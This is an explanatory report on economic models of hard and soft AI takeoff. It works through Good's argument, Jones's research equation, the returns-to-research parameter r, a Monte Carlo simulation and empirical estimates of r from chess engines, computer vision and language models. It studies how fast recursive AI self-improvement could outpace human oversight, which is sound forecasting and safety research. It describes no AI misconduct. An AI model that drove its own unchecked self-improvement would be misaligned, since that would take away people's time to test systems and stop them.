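# Economic models of hard and soft AI takeoff

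## Hard and soft takeoff, and what an economic model adds

AI takeoff is the rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human level to far beyond it. A hard takeoff takes months or less, and a soft takeoff takes years or decades. The difference matters because a slower takeoff gives people more time to test intermediate systems, or to notice that something has gone wrong and stop. Definitions vary. According to Thorstad (2022), *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "fast" for a takeoff of minutes, hours or days and calls one of months or years "moderate", so a six-month takeoff that counts as hard in this report would be moderate in his terms.

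People who take a hard takeoff seriously mostly do so because of a feedback loop. Once AI systems do much of the intellectual work of improving AI, better systems speed up the research, and faster research yields better systems. Whether the loop keeps accelerating, continues at a steady pace or fades out depends on how much extra research a better system does and how much that research improves AI. Economists already have ways of modeling such loops, since an economy also reinvests part of its output in producing more.

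### Speed, jumps and leads

Arguments about takeoff tend to conflate three questions: how fast capability rises, whether it jumps, and whether one project gets ahead of all the others.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) distinguishes how fast AI capabilities rise from how fast their effects on the world grow. For capabilities, his main measure is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. For effects, he looks at economic output. Under one test, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, output takes about two decades to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than recent growth.

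AI capabilities and their economic effects can advance at different speeds. Regulation might keep very capable systems out of most of the economy for decades. Or firms might adopt later systems faster than earlier ones, so that the effects arrive more abruptly than the capabilities did. Davidson adds that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. Steady output figures therefore don't prove that takeoff in the laboratory is soft.

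In a jump, capability passes from one level to a much higher one with hardly anything in between. Growth can be extremely fast without a jump. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) starts from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. With k below 1, the neutron level settles down. Fermi ran the pile at k = 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Had k reached 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Both curves are smooth, though the second would have been dangerous for everyone in the room. Yudkowsky treats "jerky" growth as a separate question, which matters because sufficiently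 smooth growth would let people worry less about a promising system that is still improving slowly.

A takeoff can also be fast without a single winner. Many AI systems could trade improvements and accelerate together with no project far ahead, and if that took months it would still be a hard takeoff. But an extremely fast takeoff would put one project far ahead. If some trick delivered superintelligence five seconds after its discovery (Yudkowsky's example, which even he finds implausible), no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds. At slower speeds, it is unclear whether one project would pull far ahead, and Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over this at length.

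### Good's argument and its missing premise

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the loop to the literature in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

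Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the steps. Suppose humans build a machine more intelligent than any human. It is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same, and the sequence continues unless what Chalmers calls a defeater intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. On his account, the sequence leads to superintelligence, meaning a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

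Those steps lead to a sequence of ever better machines, but they don't guarantee an explosion. Suppose one generation is 10 per cent more capable than its maker, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and the gains keep halving. Capability keeps rising but never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. If every generation gains 10 per cent instead, fifty generations multiply capability by about 117. So Good's argument needs a further premise, that each improvement leads to another of comparable size. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: as Yudkowsky quotes it, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that these systems can design. The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Fifty generations take about four years at one a month, and five centuries at one a decade.

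Thorstad thinks the premise is probably false because he expects good ideas to become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours to days. He points out that sending a machine to fish doesn't remove the problem, because the difficulty comes from the fish that are left. That seems right as far as it goes, but a better angler can still catch fish faster for a while, even as the pond thins. As Thorstad acknowledges, many defenders of the intelligence explosion also include diminishing research productivity in their models. The disagreement is about how quickly ideas become harder to find compared with how quickly researchers improve. Thorstad also puts the burden of proof on those who predict explosive growth, and Good offered no measurements. But wherever the burden lies, measurements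 are still needed to determine how quickly ideas are becoming harder to find.

Good assumed a machine that beats humans at everything, but a machine only has to be good at AI research to improve AI. Yudkowsky suggests that the most ability needed in practice is that of an AI with the talents of the mathematician John von Neumann, working on computer science in more depth and along more parallel lines than any human designers have. He reasons that if such an AI can't build something better than itself, people can't either. He guesses that an explosion, if one is possible, would begin well below that level.

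### Yudkowsky's proposal

Almost fifty years after Good, the debate still included very little formal modelling. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write its position as a curve of returns on reinvested cognitive work, showing how much capability a given amount of thinking produces when that capability is used for more thinking. He used k, the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor, as a loose label for three such positions, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy.

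With k below 1, the process fizzles out. A possible argument for this view is that search problems grow exponentially, so work w buys an improvement of only log(w). Reinvesting that improvement makes the next return log(w + log(w)). For w = 1,000, using natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and the third equals the second to three decimal places. With k slightly above 1, AI systems join the world economy as additional workers and growth speeds up gradually, much as it has with human inventors. A hard takeoff corresponds to k well above 1 with short delays. It requires an AI to make large gains by doing better computer science than its makers did, using computing power it already has or can quickly rent, and to keep reinvesting those gains until it is far ahead of human problem-solving.

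The proposal's more demanding requirement is that anyone who offers a curve must also state which past observations would refute it. Yudkowsky wanted to use evidence from evolution and computer chess this way, but the mechanics are easiest to see with computer chips. Suppose chip speeds double every 18 months while humans design them, and then the designers start running on the chips. The second doubling takes 9 months, the third takes 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. (If the speed-up feeds back continuously instead of once per doubling, the limit is about 26 months.) Chalmers calls this kind of loop a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting cleverer.

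Yudkowsky uses the 36-month example to test the sceptic's position, not as a forecast he trusts. Anyone who thinks the difficulty of improving chips rises fast enough to prevent the explosion has to apply the same difficulty curve to the past. He claims that curve would wrongly imply that human engineers made less than exponential progress. This argument is weaker than it looks because Intel's research spending also rose exponentially, as he says himself, so a fairly steep difficulty curve can fit the record once the growing effort is counted. Still, the test achieves his aim of moving the debate from intuitions about machine minds to something that can be checked.

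Hanson preferred something close to extending historical trends instead of modeling curves, because abstractions for unfamiliar cases are easy to invent and hard to test. Yudkowsky's answer draws on the economist Robert Lucas, who in 1976 examined the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment in the United States. The trade-off had appeared while the central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Similarly, a trend produced by human researchers might stop holding once the researchers are AI systems. Yudkowsky partly concedes Hanson's worry, agreeing that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

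He proposed that modellers first formalise each position separately, then build a common format showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and finally attempt a probability distribution over all the plausible curves, updated on history. He expected a handful of crude yes-or-no answers at best, and thought the answer from early attempts would most likely be "Dunno". He already believed in a hard takeoff and admitted that he would expect to find a mistake in any model that ruled one out.

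The "microeconomics" in his title refers to choice. A firm or a capable AI that meets an obstacle looks for a way round it and puts its resources where they earn most, whereas uranium doesn't push a control rod back out of the pile. If the firm or AI can choose between an investment that returns 100-fold in a year and one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour, it should take the hourly one, because reinvesting every hour for a year multiplies the stake more than 6,000 times. The word also fits later models of takeoff more plainly, because they describe a research firm's inputs and its choices among them, such as how much computing power to devote to experiments and how much to serving customers. Several of these models nevertheless borrow their equations from growth theory, the branch of macroeconomics that explains why whole economies grow.

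### The economist's tools

A production function is a rule that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Suppose a bakery makes 100 × √(bakers × ovens) loaves a day, so four bakers with four ovens make 400 loaves. Adding four bakers but no ovens raises output by 166 loaves, to 566, and adding another four raises it by only 127, to 693. Economists call this diminishing returns. It happens here because more bakers share the same ovens, whereas the catch in Thorstad's pond falls because the easy fish are gone. AI research may suffer from both problems if good ideas get harder to find and more researchers have to share the same chips.

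Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. In this bakery, one per cent more bakers yields about half a per cent more loaves, so the elasticity is 0.5, whatever the bakery's size. Elasticity is useful for AI because it doesn't require a natural unit, and research progress has none.

A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, like the water in a bath, and a flow is an amount per unit of time, like the water coming from the tap. The software level, A, is a stock. It measures how much AI work a fixed amount of computing power yields with current algorithms. Research adds to A as the tap adds to the bath. Opening the tap twice as far doubles the rate at which the bath fills but doesn't immediately change how much water is in it.

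Butter and margarine are substitutes, since a cook who runs short of one can use the other. Flour and yeast are complements, since no quantity of flour makes up for having no yeast. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere between, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. In the bakery formula σ is exactly 1, which means that enough bakers can make up for any shortage of ovens, though the number needed may be enormous. When σ is below 1, too few ovens will limit output however many bakers there are. For example, σ is 0.5 if the formula is changed to 200 ÷ (1/bakers + 1/ovens). Four bakers with four ovens still make 400 loaves, but the ovens are now a bottleneck, and no number of bakers can raise output above 800. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* similarly notes that building a house takes certain physical inputs that no amount of thinking can replace.

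### Linear, exponential and faster

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. The table starts all three at A = 1 and gives the rule for each, where dA/dt is A's rate of increase per year.

| Growth | Rule | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.75 years |
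|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Exponential | dA/dt = 0.69 × A | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Faster than exponential | dA/dt = A² ÷ 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

After one year, the level of A alone is not enough to tell the rows apart. In the last row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at two years the formula gives infinity. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula stops being accurate well before then. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which world population became infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He warns that a period of accelerating growth proves little unless there is reason to think it will last.

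Exponential growth can be slow or fast, depending on the doubling time. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. He infers that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. But with a doubling every month, the same increase takes ten months, which is a hard takeoff even though the growth rate stays constant. Accelerating growth can also start so slowly that decades pass before anyone would call it fast. A model therefore has to calculate separately whether the loop speeds up and how long it takes.

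## The feedback equation and how fast it runs

Most recent models of the feedback loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. It can explain why growth in rich economies stayed roughly steady over the twentieth century while the number of researchers kept multiplying: ideas get harder to find, so a steady pace takes more and more people. For AI software the equation is

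dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is again the software level, R is research effort, and the constant δ sets how productive a unit of effort is. Nearly everything of interest depends on λ and β.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. People working at the same time will sometimes try the same idea, or wait for one another's results. If λ is 1, none of this happens, and twice the research effort brings twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort brings 1.41 times the progress, and doubling the progress takes four times the effort.

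The exponent β (beta) represents good ideas running out, like the easy fish in Thorstad's pond. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting a poor balance between model size and training data, each of which AI researchers could do only once. With β at 0.5 and a fixed research effort, A's percentage growth rate falls as A grows, and by the time A has doubled, the rate is 71 per cent of what it was. Any β above zero makes the rate fall, and in the equation only more research effort can offset this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep improving at a stable rate.

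*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that in Jones's account the extra effort came from a growing population, which technology made possible. So there was already a feedback loop, but it ran through people, who take a couple of decades to raise and train.

### Closing the loop with AI researchers

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. A measures how much AI work those chips yield, so doubling A doubles the AI workforce. Ord writes this as labour = computing power × A. Research effort R is then proportional to A, and substituting it into Jones's equation gives

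dA/dt = k A^(1+λ−β)

where k is a constant that depends on δ and the number of chips. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress keeps accelerating with no more chips and no human help. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, even though AI systems are doing all of the research and there are more of them every month. This is the gap in Good's argument again, with a number attached.

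Cunningham and colleagues treat the exponent as the sum of two feedback loops. The first, 1 − β, is the effect of existing software on the difficulty of finding the next improvement. The second, λ, is the effect of additional AI researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a sum greater than 1, so a strong second loop can make up for a weak first one.

Economists usually write the condition λ > β as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research. In words, r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It isn't obvious why the ratio of two exponents should mean that, but Tadepalli solves Jones's equation in a way that helps:

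A^β = A₀^β + βδ × (R^λ added up over time)

Suppose research effort has been growing by a steady percentage for years. The recent past then dominates the sum, which grows in proportion to R^λ. So A^β is roughly proportional to R^λ, and A to R^(λ/β). Cumulative effort is also proportional to R, so each doubling of it brings λ/β doublings of A. If the number of researchers instead stayed constant, duplication wouldn't get any worse, and each doubling of cumulative effort would eventually bring 1/β doublings of A.

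Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, has a toy example that makes the threshold easier to see. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings last 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months, the third lasts about 1.1, and the pattern reaches infinity after 8 months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases. The difference is whether the papers needed for each doubling grow by more or less than a factor of two, since the workforce grows by exactly that. (These AI researchers never duplicate one another's work, so λ is 1, and r comes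 to about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.)

The threshold is r = 1 only if A is measured in the right units. The substitution above assumed that doubling the software level doubles research effort, which may not be true of a published measure of software progress. For example, a record of how efficiently people could train image-recognition systems doesn't directly show how many AI researchers a data centre could run. Forethought avoids this problem by defining a gain in capability as one doubling if it adds as much cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. Ord is less comfortable with this definition. He points out that if A is pure efficiency, the equation describes more and more researchers of the same ability. He would call this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound on what could happen.

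### From the threshold to a timetable

Whether r exceeds 1 doesn't settle how long a takeoff lasts, and an illustration with invented exponents shows how far apart the two questions are. Let β be 0.5, and let A start out growing at 1.1 log points a year, which is about threefold. That is close to a real figure: MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has been falling roughly threefold a year. The time A takes to grow by a factor G is then

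years = (1 − G^(β−λ)) ÷ (1.1 × (λ − β))

or ln(G) ÷ 1.1 when λ and β are equal. The table applies this to two sizes of gain. In the columns marked "sped up", automation makes research ten times faster at the outset, and the feedback starts from there.

| λ | r | 1,024-fold gain | 1,024-fold, sped up | Millionfold gain | Millionfold, sped up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.5 years | 0.45 years | 6.8 years | 0.68 years |
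| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.3 years | 0.63 years | 12.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 years | 0.91 years | 27 years | 2.7 years |

Without the initial speed-up, a 1,024-fold gain (ten doublings) takes four and a half years even in the accelerating case (r = 1.2), which would be a soft takeoff. With the speed-up, it takes eleven months even in the slowing case (r = 0.8). Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 halves the time, whereas the initial speed-up divides it by ten. A software intelligence explosion can therefore be soft, and a hard takeoff can happen with r below 1.

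All of this assumes that a 1,024-fold gain is enough to count as a takeoff, which is hard to know. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a rough comparison. Better algorithms and bigger training runs have together been raising effective training compute (computing power adjusted for algorithmic progress) by more than tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain is at most three years of progress at that rate. The step from GPT-2, which was barely coherent, to GPT-4 took between a hundred thousand and a million times as much effective compute. If getting from human level to far beyond it is a step of that size, r matters much more. With the initial speed-up, a millionfold gain takes eight months in the top row and nearly three years in the bottom one, because the feedback compounds. Each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last in the top row and 7 per cent more in the bottom row, so the gap between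 the rows is small after three doublings but large after twenty.

In the equation, multiplying research effort by N speeds up progress by a factor of N^λ, so if λ is 0.5, a tenfold speed-up takes a hundred times the effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands, and a thousandfold larger workforce would give a speed-up of about 32 if research needed only labour. Forethought is more cautious about the starting point. The first systems able to do the whole job might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few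 thousand people. Forethought roughly estimates that software efficiency, which was doubling about every six months, might double every month or two, a speed-up of three to six. Research also needs experiments, and the chips used to run them don't multiply along with the workforce.

Forethought makes the same point about low r with its own example of a fizzle. Software doubles in the first month after full automation, and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last: 30 days, then 41, 55, 74 and 100. These five doublings produce a roughly 30-fold gain in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very loosely, with the current yearly improvement in leading systems, including gains from hardware and spending, except that it would come when AI could already do all of AI research. Anyone who plans to freeze the supply of chips at that point and take a year to think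 should probably not assume that the systems will stop improving.

These numbers assume that λ is 1. The change in doubling time from one doubling to the next depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas r is their ratio. At r = 3 with no duplicated effort (λ = 1), each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and a process that starts with a 30-day doubling reaches infinity in 81 days. If r is still 3 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the last, and the total is 145 days. Duplicated effort therefore makes both explosions and fizzles more gradual, even when r is the same.

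Timetables in the literature therefore depend on the starting growth rate and λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 and calculate that, if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. The top row of the table also has an r of 1.2, but without the initial speed-up its growth rate would take more than eight years to rise tenfold.

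### Infinity and ceilings

When λ exceeds β, the curve steepens until it reaches infinity on a definite date. In the top row of the table, that date is 9.1 years after the start, or eleven months with the initial speed-up. In the slower version, A has grown about 3.9-billion-fold by a year before that date, and infinitely many more doublings occur in the final year. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of curve. Tadepalli confirms that in his version of the model, growth accelerates under exactly the same condition that makes it reach infinity, though Ord shows that other growth equations can accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date.

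Neither this date nor the one in the 1960 population model should be read as a forecast. Ord follows physicists in treating an infinity in a model as a useful sign of where the model must break down and something it left out must take over. For example, the equation for the top row includes no limit on how good software can get and no minimum time for training the next system. These constraints could be negligible at first and still dominate later.

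The date at which the equation reaches infinity is also a poor guide to speed. Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.51 moves that date from 9.1 years away to 91, but the time needed for a 1,024-fold gain rises only from 4.5 years to 6.1. Over the credible part of the curve, the world with the lower λ therefore has about a third more time to prepare, even though its date is ten times as far away.

The equation has no ceiling on A. Exponential growth in nature is often the lower part of an S-curve, and Ord expects that accelerating growth could level off too. The simplest way to add a ceiling K is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/K), which is close to 1 while A is small and shrinks to zero as A approaches K. In the top row, with A starting at 1 and a ceiling of 10,000, a 1,024-fold gain takes 4.6 years instead of 4.5. The growth rate stops rising when A reaches one-eleventh of the ceiling, and A no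 longer becomes infinite. If the ceiling is 1,000, the 1,024-fold gain never happens. A near ceiling prevents a takeoff, while a distant one barely affects its early course, so it matters how far the ceiling is above the first systems that can do all of AI research.

Forethought handles the limit differently, by letting r itself decline. At the fundamental limits of fixed hardware, r has to be 0 because there are no improvements left to find, and the acceleration ends earlier, when r falls below 1. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limits to lie just above human level. Humans are presumably the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, but that doesn't make them the cleverest possible. Eth and Davidson also expect training the first fully automated AI researchers to take far more computation than a human brain is estimated to use by adulthood, which would leave plenty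 of inefficiency to remove. However, the brain shows only that such efficiency is possible for something, not that AI researchers can reach it on the chips they have. If r declines as research progresses, earlier automation makes an explosion more likely, since less of the easy progress has been used up by then.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) build a model from a threshold, a starting speed and a ceiling. They hold computing power fixed from the moment when AI can do all of AI research. Their first input is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software progress becomes once those systems start work. They let it range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The second is r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The third is the distance to the effective limits of software.

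Since none of these inputs is known precisely, Davidson and Houlden run the model many times. Each run draws a value for every input from its range, with every doubling within the range equally likely. Progress then starts at the drawn speed, accelerates or slows according to r, and can't go past the ceiling. The share of runs that pass a given mark is the estimated probability of passing it. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten at about 20 per cent. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, from chips and software combined. Software has supplied about half of that progress, so three years of overall progress would take roughly six years' worth of software progress.

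The 60 per cent figure depends at least as much on the initial speed-up as on the feedback loop. Suppose r were exactly 1 in every run, so that progress never accelerated, and the ceiling never limited it. An initial speed-up of 6 would then produce six years of software progress in one year. In the range that Davidson and Houlden chose, the initial speed-up exceeds 6 in 60 per cent of draws and 20 in 17 per cent, so the model gives almost the published probabilities even without the feedback. The feedback does change individual runs, but r is above 1 in about 58 per cent of draws and below it in the rest, so the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down largely offset one another in the totals. A sceptic who accepts the model but wants to argue for lower probabilities has good reason to question the initial speed-up first.

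The ceiling is the most speculative input. The researchers set it by interviewing people about how software might become more efficient than the human brain and how large those gains could be, then asking others to review the results. In a discussion of the paper, one of the researchers agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range they used, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more probable. That follows if most of the added range consists of higher ceilings, but a wider range could also include lower ones. If the ceiling is less than ten years' worth of progress away, ten years of progress can't happen in one year, whatever the value of r.

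## Measuring how quickly research gets harder

Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from progress that soon fades to progress that accelerates sharply. Narrowing that range is hard because the feedback loop doesn't exist yet, so nobody can observe it. Economists instead use the record of decades of human work on software to estimate how many times A doubles with each doubling of effort. Applying that estimate to takeoff means assuming that r would stay the same if AI systems did the work.

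### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual estimate needs only two numbers. After years of steady growth in research effort, Jones's equation makes A roughly proportional to R^(λ/β), so A's growth rate is λ/β times that of R. That gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of R)

If research effort grows by 10 per cent a year and A grows by 12 per cent, r is 1.2. At the much higher rates common in AI, the growth rates have to be logarithmic, so a yearly tripling is a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

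When growth isn't steady, the division can give a badly wrong estimate of r. Suppose the number of researchers in a field never changes. They still find improvements, though more and more slowly, so A grows while R doesn't, and the ratio is infinite whatever the true r. When a field starts hiring fast, the ratio is too low, because effort grows before the extra improvements arrive. AI companies may well be in this position, since Tadepalli dates the rapid growth of their staff from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He also acknowledges that his figure for staff growth mostly covers the period since late 2022, while his main figure for efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025.

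Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* that when A and R both grow exponentially, every pair of exponents with the same ratio fits the data equally well. Such data can be used to estimate r but not λ, which affects how long an explosion lasts. In the earlier example with r = 3, it lasted 81 or 145 days depending on λ.

### A whole economy and a chess engine

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), which measures how much research traditional industries need for each further gain. For the United States as a whole, they compared productivity (the output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain) with the number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of male graduates. According to Erdil and colleagues,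 productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014 and research input by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate, from a slightly different calculation, is 0.32. At that value, doubling productivity takes almost nine times as much cumulative research.

Erdil and colleagues then fitted Jones's equation to the same figures, with random variation added. They got an r of about 0.25, but by the usual statistical standards they couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two series rise together so closely that 67 years of data provide only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Anyone who trusts the 0.32 figure therefore needs other grounds for believing that this measure of research drove this measure of productivity.

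Bloom and colleagues knew how hard it is to match research to results. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but couldn't work out whose research to count because the price depended on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

Returns to research can also be high outside software. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that r is about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be somewhat too high. With an r of 7, each doubling of performance takes only about 10 per cent more cumulative research. Chips still get harder to improve, but slowly enough that researchers who got faster with every chip would easily keep up if chip-making required only research.

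The most detailed software record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues converted its playing strength into efficiency, counting a gain of about 99 Elo rating points as one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform. With 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, they could estimate the exponents separately, and found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83. The standard error of r is 0.15, which Tadepalli converts into a 95 per cent range of 0.53 to 1.12. In this case there is statistical evidence that effort affects progress, although some of the influence may run the other way if contributors run more tests when the project looks promising.

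Stockfish also shows how misleading the simple division can be. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. With the fitted exponents, 23 per cent more testing each year would eventually support efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. The simple division therefore implies that a closed loop would accelerate strongly, while the fuller analysis suggests that it would more likely slow down.

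### Estimates for AI and related software

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had far less data. For each field, they took one average doubling time for efficiency from the literature and counted the people who had published in it. Since one observation can't determine several unknowns, they started from a wide spread of possible values for r, with 90 per cent of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and calculated how much the observation narrowed it. The resulting median estimates of r range from 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of planning under constraints, to 3.5 for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

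SAT solvers came out highest, despite improving more slowly than computer vision, because their research workforce grew much more slowly. The published figures imply that the number of authors grew by only about 9 per cent a year, while in computer vision it nearly doubled annually. SAT solver efficiency doubled every two years, compared with every nine months in computer vision. The two-year figure is a loose estimate, which Erdil and his coauthors inferred from a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years.

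Forethought combines these results with a broader comparison. In a survey of algorithms of all kinds, the median class improved by 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by roughly 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with particular caution. Another reason for caution is that close to half of the algorithm classes in the survey hardly improved, so the median class sits just above a large group whose r would be near zero.

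Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates of r for AI upwards, because these mostly leave out gains made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, and don't fully reflect new capabilities. They think each omission could make the estimate too low by up to a factor of two, and their best guess for r is 1 to 4. The multipliers are judgements, and they only make sense for measures of A that leave these gains out. Applying them to a rate of progress that already covers the whole development process would count those gains twice.

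The remaining estimates come from Tadepalli's literature survey. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US productivity | 0.32 | not given |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
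| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Forethought | AI software | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, judged from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
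| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. For example, Erdil and his coauthors' ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming are 90 per cent intervals, while Forethought's range is a judgement. Several central values fall between 1.2 and 1.4, but they all rest on computer vision, so they don't confirm one another. Only the ranges for language models and SAT solvers lie entirely above 1. The language-model estimate is the most relevant, since Forethought thinks automated researchers will most likely be based on language models, but it depends heavily on how fast language models have been improving.

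### The rate of algorithmic progress

The next table divides three yearly rates of software progress by three yearly rates of growth in effort. Researchers have proposed figures close to each of these six rates for AI.

| Growth in A | r if effort grows 1.23-fold | r if effort grows 2.4-fold | r if effort grows 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
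| 10-fold | 11 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Even if everyone agreed that effort triples every year, r could be anywhere from 0.37 to 2.1.

Much of the literature uses an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. As Tadepalli reports, the computing power needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A simpler check gives a similar rate. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

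Other studies try to include everything that developers do to get more out of a given amount of computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns*, treat growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete as the joint result of more computing power and better algorithms. Their rate for algorithms is about 3.5-fold a year. Tadepalli reports a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold for this rate, which includes the tenfold rate that Ho (2026) estimates. Both estimates cover the same broad category, so they can't differ because one covers only pretraining, and the interval is too wide to show that they conflict. Cunningham and colleagues add that estimates of the computing power behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, which makes any measurement of recent progress less reliable.

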